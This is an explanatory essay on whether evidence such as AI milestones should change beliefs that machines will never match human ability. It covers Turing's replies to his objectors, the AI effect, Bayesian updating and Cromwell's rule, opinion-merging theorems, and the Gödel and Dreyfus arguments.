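# Whether evidence changes people's minds about machines matching human ability

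## The two positions and what they claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating, proving theorems and holding a conversation. People have disagreed about how far this can go since the first electronic computers. Those who take the "never" position think machines will never match people across the full range of human abilities, while those who take the convergence view think machines eventually will, whether soon or late. Both views concern human-level ability, which means performing as well as people on the tasks people do. Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

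Few people state the "never" position as flatly as Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They class the brain and nervous system as a complex dynamic system and argue that no mathematics can model such a system in a form that a computer could run, so no computer will do what the brain does. In the University at Buffalo's press release for the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), they compare building such a machine to building a perpetual motion machine, and add that nobody can engineer a machine to rival even a crow. They also hold that gradual progress in the field brings machines no closer in practice to what the human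 brain can do.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in a revised second edition, after three years in which language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate more) improved greatly. That is consistent with their premises, since an argument from the limits of mathematics does not depend on how good the machines of 2022 were. But Smith also relied partly on the flaws of those machines when he dismissed the good outputs of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as "clever parlor tricks" in the press release because they were mixed with embarrassing errors. That observation is about one program, and later programs could make it outdated.

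An earlier proponent of the convergence view was Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory of the digital computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a reason for the same expectation in 2002, quoted on the website Counterbalance: "we are machines". If a person is a highly ordered collection of biomolecules, then one kind of machine with human ability already exists, and engineers only have to find out how to build another. Landgrebe and Smith also locate intelligence in the brain, but they disagree with Brooks about whether anyone can reproduce it in a computer.

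### Four claims that sound like "never"

Someone who says that machines will never do what people do may mean any of these:

- Machines cannot match people in principle, whatever engineers achieve.
- Present methods will not get there.
- It will not happen in our lifetime.
- Machines may match what people do, but without understanding or consciousness.

Only the claim of impossibility in principle rules out machines ever matching human ability. A person can hold any or all of the other three and still expect machines to match human performance one day.

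Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). His scepticism is easy to misclassify because it concerns only one kind of program, and he works on other designs himself. If language models stall, he will have been right, but that would not weaken the convergence view, because another design may succeed.

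People move just as easily from doubting a date to saying "never". The University at Buffalo opens its press release with Elon Musk's 2020 forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, and answers that this won't happen, "not by 2025, not ever!" Someone who holds the convergence view but thinks progress is slow, and so expects human-level machines in 2150, would agree with "not by 2025" and reject "not ever".

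Sceptics about machine minds are the hardest to classify. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote the essay *How Hard Is Chess* for *Time* during the 1997 match between Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He wrote that computers as we know them will never have minds, and that the gap between people and their imitations is permanent. In the same essay, he doubted that there is any human behaviour computers can't fake in the long run, and he found it conceivable that they would one day "be better than humans at nearly everything". Taken alone, his claim about minds fits the "never" position, but it concerns what goes on inside the machine, so no game result or exam score could count against it, and he would not expect one to.

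The boundaries between the claims are disputed. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith have shown human-level AI to be impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible. If he is right, their book, despite the "never" in its title, supports the weaker claim that present methods will not produce human-level AI. Smith says in the press release that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. He doesn't expect one, but by naming a discovery that would prove him wrong, he leaves open that human-level AI is possible.

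### Turing's objectors

Turing treated the dispute as one about evidence even before the field was called "artificial intelligence". He set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. He then made two forecasts. The first was that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The second, less famous forecast was that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

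Turing admitted in his paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Meanwhile, he tried to rebut the reasons people gave for already being sure of the answer. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, said that Turing had meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda.

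One family of objections held that machines might do everything their defenders mentioned but would never do X. Turing collected examples of X, including being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noted that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, and each served one narrow purpose and was useless for a slightly different one, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing called this scientific induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to a general rule, but he objected to the sample. He compared it to the reasoning of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

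Turing also argued that the machines people had seen were unrepresentative because they had almost no memory. Until recently, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. The Manchester computer he worked with held about 165,000 binary digits, and he would have been surprised if playing the imitation game well needed more than a billion. He thought the complaint that machines show little variety of behaviour just meant that they have little storage. So the observations behind claims that a machine could "never do X" were accurate, but they were poor evidence about machines that nobody had built.

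This reply weakens one reason for believing that machines will never match human ability, but it gives no reason to think that bigger machines will succeed, which is why Turing had to ask his readers to wait. Anyone who projects human-level ability from a few years of fast progress is also generalising from a short stretch of history.

Turing responded similarly to Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who took her to be describing the machines of her time and left open whether some machine could think for itself. On Turing's reading, the evidence available to Lovelace had not encouraged her to believe that a machine could originate anything, but a later reader might have better evidence.

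The objection that Turing called "heads in the sand" contains no evidence. It is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the matter. He said we like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like this superiority to be necessary, because then we couldn't lose it. He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. This objection rests on the wish to be superior rather than, like the other one, on a lifetime of looking at machines. Turing did not think it substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

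Turing also sorted his opponents by whether a test could change their minds. Some relied on mathematical logic, which shows that for any given computing machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly. He thought most of these people would accept the imitation game as a basis for discussion, and that most of those who argued from consciousness might come to accept it too. But people who believed that only immortal souls think, or who found the prospect of thinking machines too dreadful, "would probably not be interested in any criteria". It is still worth finding out whether a test could change the mind of anyone on either side of this dispute.

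Turing's willingness to follow evidence was admirable, but it led him astray once in the paper because the data were bad. He judged the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming. He wrote that it was very difficult to rearrange one's ideas to fit such facts, but he made the effort and proposed putting players of the game in a telepathy-proof room. The telepathy experiments were later discredited.

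### The AI effect

Turing also noticed that people who said "never" were not much impressed when told how a machine could do one of the things on the list, because they thought the method, being mechanical, was "really rather base". Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed this up: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Tesler notes in *CV* that people usually quote him as having said this of artificial intelligence. He explains that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they think is unique, so to them anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

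The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting an ability as real intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described it in *Machines Who Think* as an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers keep only the problems they have not solved. Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation.

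The usual example is chess, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stopped believing required thought after he saw how well a machine could play. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls that Hofstadter speculated in that 1979 book that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Hofstadter thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, who went on to win the match. The New York Times asked several thinkers what this meant, in a report available as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can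 fly without flapping wings. He still considered music and literature out of reach for the time being, and said he would find it terrible if a computer created them at an artistic level.

Hofstadter had reason to revise his view, even though the last remark sounds like Turing's heads in the sand. He had tied champion chess to general intelligence, and a machine with no general intelligence was now close to champion strength. Others were surprised too. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of AI research, told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that Deep Blue's eventual victory "challenged the fundamental hypothesis that AI had grown up with". Researchers had expected a champion program to build on knowledge and experience, but Deep Blue won by massive calculation. So a person who downgrades chess after the fact may be refusing to learn from the result, or may have learned something true about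 chess. Whether it is fair to change a test afterwards depends on what the person had said the test was for.

### What it means to update

Updating means changing the probability one gives a claim in response to evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a machine will probably never write a good novel, and a program then produces a decent short story. She should ask how surprising the story would be if she were right, and how surprising if she were wrong. If it would be equally surprising either way, she has no reason to change her probability. If it would be much more surprising if she were right, she should become less confident, and the bigger the difference, the more her confidence should fall. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the exact size of the change.

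Several people drew different conclusions from the 1996 chess match between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov describes how Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it, a move he had thought a computer would never make. He concluded that he had glimpsed artificial intelligence. Hofstadter also changed his mind, but by lowering his opinion of chess. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, said he would call what Deep Blue does thinking. The philosopher John Searle did not change his mind and compared the machine to a pocket calculator.

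A fair assessment of these people considers what they expected as well as how far they changed their minds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can outperform people in confined settings that run entirely on rules, so a computer's win at chess is roughly what they would expect and gives them little reason to change their minds. The same win contradicted what Hofstadter had predicted in 1979. Expectations matter for the convergence view too. Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. People who shared his optimism had something to learn from the delay, at least about the pace of progress, even though the machine did eventually win.

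The relevant facts are what people believed beforehand, what they should have expected to see if they were right, and what they believe now. Experiments, polls and forecasting records provide these to varying degrees. We can use them to examine whether people change their views at all when machines do something new or fail to do it on time, how much they change them, and whether that is too little given the evidence they had.

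## How evidence should move a belief in "never"

"Never" is a claim about every future date, while "some day" requires only one date on which machines match people. One machine that matched people across the full range of human abilities would therefore refute "never" and prove "some day", but no amount of waiting can prove "never" or refute "some day". If nobody has built such a machine by 2500, it might still arrive in 2501, so someone who holds the convergence view can still say that it will take longer, and someone who holds the "never" position still has no proof.

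So both views are consistent with any present gap between machines and people, and only claims about a particular date or ability can be proved wrong in the meantime. Simon's ten-year forecast for chess and Hofstadter's speculation about chess programs were both wrong, and neither error settled whether machines would ever match people in general. But evidence can make one answer more probable without settling the question.

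### Bayes' rule in odds

Odds are another way of writing a probability. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of "never", and gives the convergence view the other 10 per cent, holds "never" at odds of 9 to 1, or 9:1. Bayes' rule is simplest in this form, which Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use to compare how two people should respond to the same data. For the two views here it reads:

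P(never | E) / P(convergence | E) = [P(E | never) / P(E | convergence)] × [P(never) / P(convergence)]

E is the evidence, and P(never | E) is the probability of "never" after taking E into account. The fraction in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if "never" is true divided by its probability if convergence is true. Belief in "never" should rise if this ratio is above 1, fall if it is below 1, and stay the same if it is 1.

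Suppose the person at 9:1 sees machines reach five milestones, such as passing a medical exam or proving an open theorem. Suppose also that the milestones are independent, and that each is twice as likely if convergence is true. Each one halves the odds on "never", so they go from 9:1 to 9:2, 9:4, 9:8, 9:16 and finally 9:32. That is a probability of 9/41, or about 22 per cent. People who start elsewhere end up in very different places:

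| Belief in "never" at the start | After one milestone | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 82% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 98% | 76% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 97% | 49% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A person who goes from 99.9 to 97 per cent has responded to the evidence in exactly the same way as one who goes from 90 to 22, though the first looks more stubborn. Undoing a tenfold increase in the starting odds takes a little over three more of these milestones. So a very confident sceptic can be reasonable even if her estimate hardly changes for years, as long as it keeps falling.

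The factor of two is an assumption, and much of the disagreement is about that number. If a person thinks all five milestones are just as likely under "never" as under convergence, much as Landgrebe and Smith expect computers to win at chess, every likelihood ratio is 1, and she should keep her starting probability, whether it was 90 per cent or 50.

If success at a task is equally probable under both views, so is failure. Someone who doesn't count one program's passing an exam as evidence against "never" therefore can't count another program's failure as evidence for it. Suppose she instead gives a program an 80 per cent chance of passing if convergence is true and a 40 per cent chance if "never" is true. If she starts out 90 per cent confident in "never", a pass should lower her confidence to 82 per cent and a failure should raise it to 96. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result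 is, these average exactly 90. The same is true whatever numbers she chooses, because a person who follows Bayes' rule can't expect, on average, to end up more confident than she is now. This requirement is known as the martingale property. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that real beliefs often violate it by shifting in predictable directions.

The example also assumes that the five milestones are independent, which is generous. All five may come from one improvement to one kind of program. Once the first has happened, the other four may be nearly certain whichever view is true, so they add almost no evidence. If they add none, the five together are worth a single factor of two, and the person at 90 per cent should drop only to 82. If each of the later four still carries a little information, say a factor of 1.2, she should drop to about 68.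 She should ask how surprising each new result is, given the results she already has. The same applies to failures. If language models make ten kinds of mistake for one underlying reason, a sceptic has one piece of evidence rather than ten.

### Why certainty blocks evidence

If someone is 100 per cent sure of "never", their odds on it are infinite, and they stay infinite however many times they are halved. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against such certainty and called his advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the leaders of the Church of Scotland to consider that they might be mistaken. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley as saying that a person who gives a claim zero probability "will never be influenced by any data". He recommended leaving a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese.

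*Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (Cook, 2008) illustrates the rule with a musician who says he can identify composers and a drunk who says he can predict coin tosses. Each is right ten times out of ten. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the chance of doing this by luck is 1 in 1,024. Someone who gave the musician's claim even odds should now be 99.9 per cent sure of it. Someone who gave the drunk's claim one chance in a million should now give it about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times more than before. Someone who thought the drunk's claim impossible will still think so, however many tosses he calls correctly.

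The rule has an exception that matters for arguments of principle. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* allows probabilities of 0 and 1 only for what logic can show to be false or true, so someone with a proof that machines cannot match people could be certain of "never" without breaking the rule. But an argument about brains and computers also has premises about the world, and the person who accepts it may have made a mistake. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that some people would extend the rule to logical facts. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure that such an argument is sound, and would give "never" even odds if it weren't. Her probability for "never" is then 97.5 per cent, and five independent milestones, each with a likelihood ratio of one half, would lower it to 55 per cent.

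### What waiting does

Years without a human-level machine can't refute the claim that one will arrive some day, but they can make that claim less probable. Suppose someone gives "never" a probability of 50 per cent and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over the next 50 years. If 25 years pass with no such machine, she has 25 points left on the remaining years and 50 on "never", so her probability for "never" should rise to 50 out of 75, or 67 per cent. It would be 56 per cent after 10 years and 83 per cent after 40.

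After 50 years she would be certain of "never", but only because she had wrongly given no probability to arrival after year 50, which broke Cromwell's rule in the other direction. If she had kept half of her convergence probability for later dates, 50 empty years would have taken her only to 67 per cent. If she had spread it evenly over 500 years, the first 25 would have moved her from 50 to just over 51. Delay should therefore greatly weaken belief in convergence among people who expected machines soon, and barely affect it among people who expected them late. If someone believes in convergence but won't give any dates, delay can't count against his belief, much as milestones can't count against the belief of a sceptic who expected them all.

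Machines can also reach milestones during the wait. After 25 years, the person in the example holds "never" at odds of 2:1. If machines have also reached five independent milestones by then, each twice as likely if a human-level machine is still to come as if one will never come, her odds become 2:32 and her belief in "never" falls to about 6 per cent. Her estimate would have been badly wrong if she had considered only the missing machine or only the milestones.

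### When opinions merge

It seems that two people who follow Bayes' rule and see the same evidence should eventually agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) summarizes it as showing that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree given enough common data.

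The theorem concerns two people who watch the same endless sequence of observations, each with a probability for every way it could go. These probabilities can differ by any amount, as long as the two people agree about which events have a probability above zero. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this condition as requiring that they "agree on what events are possible". Both are then certain that, after enough observations, their probabilities for every future event will become and remain arbitrarily close.

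People who start with very different beliefs may need a lot of evidence before they agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One starts out expecting 11 per cent heads and the other 89. After 600 tosses they almost agree about the next toss, but their probabilities for some events in the long run of future tosses still differ by 0.23. By the lecture's approximation, reducing that difference to 0.05 would take about 14,000 tosses. (Strictly, a different theorem guarantees agreement for a coin with a fixed bias.) Unlike coin tosses, milestones in AI are few and depend on one another.

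Blackwell and Dubins caution in their paper that the merging they describe applies to opinions that take the observations into account. Two people's earlier opinions about the distant future need never converge, so time alone doesn't bring people closer to agreement if they don't look at the evidence.

A zero prior breaks the theorem's condition in only one direction. Suppose a woman is certain of "never", while a man gives it 50 per cent and spreads the rest over all future dates. He thinks everything she considers possible is possible too, and QuantEcon shows that this is enough for her to be certain that their opinions will merge. She is sure that no machine will arrive and that his belief will gradually approach hers, while hers stays the same. He thinks there is only an even chance of their opinions merging this way. If a machine does arrive, an event to which she gave zero probability,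 she can't use Bayes' rule to update her belief, because she would have to divide by zero.

If the second person were instead certain that machines will match people some day, without naming a date, each year without such a machine would be consistent with both views. The first person would keep putting the probability at zero and the second at 100 per cent.

A later version of the theorem drops the requirement that the two people agree about what is possible. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, shows that either two people's forecasts will converge or at least one person will be discredited. A forecaster is discredited when someone could grow rich without limit by betting against the forecasts. This only helps if both people make forecasts that can lose a bet, and someone who says only "never" or "some day" has not made one.

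### Saving a belief by changing something else

A milestone usually bears on "never" through some further assumption, which the examples so far have left out. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists always test a group of hypotheses together. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this point to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

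*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) begins with two cases from astronomy. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. In 1846, observers found Neptune about where the two had calculated it would be. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Other astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it doesn't exist. General relativity explained the orbit without it. Protecting a theory by changing another assumption led to a discovery in one case and a mistake in the other, so it can't be irrational in itself.

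Probability theory can say how the blame should fall. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which h is the central belief, a is the side assumption, and d is an observation that rules out the two together but is certain otherwise:

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of "never" and also gives some credence to the assumption that only a machine with the full range of human abilities could become world chess champion. If both are true, no machine will ever be champion. If a machine then wins, a person who had been 90 per cent sure of the assumption should lower their belief in "never" to 47 per cent. Someone who had been 50 per cent sure of it should fall to 82 per cent, and someone who had been 10 per cent sure should fall to 89 per cent. In the 50 per cent case, if the person thought the assumption equally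 likely whether or not "never" was true, their belief in the assumption should fall to 9 per cent, a much larger drop than in their belief in "never". Hofstadter's change of mind about chess has this form, although he was not defending "never".

The middle case gives the same answer as one milestone with a likelihood ratio of one half, because if she is 50 per cent sure that chess needs everything a person has, then under "never" she should have given a machine champion a 50 per cent chance. Someone who explains away five milestones in a row, each time by dropping a separate assumption that she had held at 50 per cent, should end up at 22 per cent, just like the person in the first example. Such excuses are legitimate, but each one should lower her belief in "never", and the more she trusted the assumption before it failed, the larger the drop should be. This is why it matters whether she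 is right if she now says that she never thought chess needed intelligence.

The convergence view also relies on side assumptions, most often about speed. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of convergence, and 50 per cent sure that it will come by a certain date if it comes at all. If the date passes without convergence, their confidence in it should also drop to 82 per cent. If they set a new date and that passes too, their confidence should drop again.

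Philosophers have long criticized explanations that people invent only to rescue a theory. In Gershman's mathematical account, a good explanation of this kind differs from a bad one only in how probable it was beforehand and how well it predicts what happened. An assumption that seemed implausible before the evidence arrived therefore can't protect a belief much.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

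The same evidence can also move two people in opposite directions. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups came away more convinced of what they already believed. Many psychologists took this kind of polarisation as a clear sign of irrationality.

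Jern and colleagues show that two people can rationally move in opposite directions on the same evidence. If they agree about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nothing else matters, they must move in the same direction. They can diverge when a further unknown affects what the evidence means. In one of the models of the death penalty experiment, that unknown is whether expert opinion is on the right side. If the experts are right, a study has a 90 per cent chance of supporting the true conclusion, but if they are wrong, bias reduces that chance to 50 per cent. Two conflicting studies are therefore much more probable if the experts are wrong. One reader is 80 per cent sure that the penalty deters, and 80 per cent sure that the experts think otherwise. The conflict should make her more confident that the experts are wrong, and since she thinks they disagree with her, her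 confidence that the penalty deters should rise to 88 per cent. A second reader with the opposite opinions should go from 20 per cent to 12.

The same thing could happen with beliefs about machines. A sceptic who thinks the experts are carried away by hype and an enthusiast who thinks they are too cautious could both read one report of a program reasoning well and another of it reasoning badly, and each would have grounds to become more confident. Jern and colleagues don't claim that this explains what happened in 1979, only that nobody has ruled it out. They also generated belief structures at random to check whether their examples were unusual. Among structures in which divergence was possible, it occurred in roughly 5 to 12 per cent of trials.

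They then tested whether people behave this way, using a medical puzzle that nobody would feel strongly about. They showed 417 people recruited online how common four diseases were, grouped into two classes, and then gave them two contradictory test results. Some participants should have become more certain of the class they already thought more likely, because one result pointed to a disease so rare that the test was probably wrong. When the researchers reminded participants that the two tests couldn't both be right and asked which was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of this group became more certain, against 22 per cent of a control group for whom the results should have cancelled out. Without the question, the most common response in this group was to become *less* certain, which was wrong. The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems fair because people took some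 account of what the evidence meant, but many got it wrong.

This defence also has a limit. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions require a person's present opinion to match her best estimate of her future rational opinion. On those assumptions, two people may diverge, but neither can predict which way the evidence will move her. Dorst thinks that people often can predict this and are still rational, so he rejects the standard assumptions. Anyone who keeps them has to count predictable polarisation as irrational.

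### Telling good reasons from stubbornness

A sceptic whose belief in "never" barely changes after a run of milestones may have started at 99.9 per cent, or may have expected the milestones all along. She may also count the milestones as one result, or have dropped an assumption she never trusted much. From outside, all of these look the same as refusing to consider the evidence. Gershman concludes that such resistance "does not by itself indicate irrationality", but adds that it doesn't show people to be rational either.

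Some ways of responding to evidence can't be defended like this. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. A sceptic does the same if she treats a program's failures as proof of its limits and its successes as proof that the task was trivial. An enthusiast also does this if he takes every success as progress and every failure as a problem that engineers are about to solve. Another mistake is to ignore an unwelcome result because it is probably spurious. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the result was sound, it should still carry some weight, and people who ignore it become too confident.

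To show that someone has made one of these mistakes, a researcher needs to know the person's prior and likelihood ratio. According to Gershman, many experiments have measured or fixed both. Typically, people use their prior and the evidence but don't combine them as Bayes' rule requires, sometimes giving too much weight to the prior and sometimes to the evidence. A change in belief that looks small, whether about machines or anything else, is therefore not enough to establish under-reaction.

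## Arguments that machines cannot match people, and what could refute them

An argument of principle tries to show, before anyone has built the machine, that no machine can match people. If the argument is sound, new milestones don't count against it, because each is something machines could always have done. A critic can look for a false premise or a bad inference, or can identify a result that the argument rules out and wait to see whether it happens.

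In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) sorts objections to language models by the kind of limit proposed. One objection is that no computer can produce human-level language, or that none can in a reasonable time. Another is that a computer could, but no program could learn how from a feasible amount of data. A third is that some kinds of program can't represent the skill, whatever they learn. For instance, a program that picks each word by looking only at the last few can't add arbitrarily long numbers. A fourth is that language isn't a computation. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these objections are really about learning, even when they sound like claims about a stronger limit.

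Sceptics often present several arguments together. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), a blog essay, lists Gödel's theorem, the Chinese Room, the problem of common sense, the role of the body and quantum effects in the brain as challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer. These five arguments can't simply be added together to make a stronger case. The Chinese Room, for example, begins by supposing that a machine has already matched a person in conversation, which some of the others are meant to show is impossible.

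### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if the rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's proof applies to any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. He showed how to write a sentence about numbers, called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". Because the system is consistent, it cannot prove G. G is therefore true, and the system's theorems do not include every truth about numbers.

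The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. A computer follows fixed rules, so the mathematical statements it can produce are the theorems of some formal system. Suppose someone claims that a particular computer is equivalent to Lucas's mind. Lucas writes down the Gödel sentence G for that computer's system. The computer can't prove G, but Lucas can see that it is true, so he and the computer are not equivalent. If engineers add G to the axioms, they have a new machine with a new G, and he repeats the argument. Looking back on the paper, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explained that he chose Gödel's theorem over one of Turing's, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers, because Gödel's raises the question of truth as well as proof.

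Lucas's argument depends on his being able to see that G is true. Anyone, including the computer, can prove that if the system is consistent, then G is true. But to conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. Mathematicians have good reason to trust some simple systems, but a system that captured everything Lucas could ever prove would be enormous, and no one could inspect its rules. Experts also make mistakes about much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted his own until Bertrand Russell sent him a contradiction in it in 1902.

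People may not be consistent, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, while people are selective about what they accept and usually withdraw a statement when someone shows them that it contradicts another. He treated human contradictions as occasional malfunctions. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that people are hopelessly inconsistent, but it doesn't show that Lucas can know his beliefs would be consistent once he had corrected all his mistakes, and his argument needs that knowledge. Engineers could also build a machine that withdraws its mistakes.

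Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first, but he knew that his theorem left both possibilities open. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, concedes that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it too is a finite system. In that case, the limit can't show that people are ahead of machines.

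Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he expected a future theory joining quantum mechanics to gravity to describe it. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose still allows that thought could be some kind of computation, though not one that an ordinary computer could carry out.

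Experiments can bear on this physical claim. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states Penrose needed would break down in microtubules within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while nerve cells take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his figures. If Tegmark is right, Penrose's proposed mechanism would not work, but the argument from Gödel would be unaffected.

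The argument from Gödel is compatible with a machine passing any particular exam or proving any particular theorem. A programmer could store any finite list of theorems in a computer and have it print them, so a program that proved every theorem people have ever proved would be consistent with what Lucas believed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* states that if the argument is correct, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. But that holds only for machines that work as computers do. Lucas allowed that people might one day make something with a mind of its own, but said it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. Most people would call it a machine and say it proved the convergence view right.

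### Skill, context and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher, started from everyday skill instead of mathematics. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the AI of his day, which reasoned from facts and rules that programmers had written down. He thought only beginners work this way. A learner driver changes gear at the speed his instructor gave him, while an experienced driver changes when it feels right and would drive worse if she stopped to apply a rule.

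Dreyfus's main argument was that a program working from a list of facts could not pick out the relevant ones. In one of his examples, a children's story by the AI researcher Eugene Charniak, two girls are shopping for a birthday present for Jack. One chooses a kite, and the other warns her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Every reader knows that "it" is the new kite, although the old one was mentioned last. To work this out, a program would have to use facts about presents, shops and children who own two of something, and ignore millions of others. A rule for picking out relevant facts would need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they are always already in some situation, with a body, needs and an upbringing that make some things stand out.

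AI researchers had met a related difficulty, the frame problem. After an event, a program has to determine which of its beliefs still hold without checking them all. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later argued that human-level thought requires solving this problem. Guerzhoy replies that the general frame problem is intractable, but that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. If people get by with rough solutions, machines may be able to as well.

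The regress is a problem for rules that programmers write, but a language model learns to tell what is relevant from examples, as Dreyfus said people do. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made of sentences like the one about the kite, in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90 per cent of them right. Some of the sentences turned out to be solvable from word associations alone, so the result doesn't show that the models had common sense in general, but it is still more than Dreyfus's regress gave reason to expect.

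Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, had seen by the late 1980s that neural networks could act skilfully without rules, so they raised a different objection. A network can generalize from any set of examples in many ways, and it will generalize as people do only if it treats the same things as similar. They thought this would require human needs and emotions, and something like a human body.

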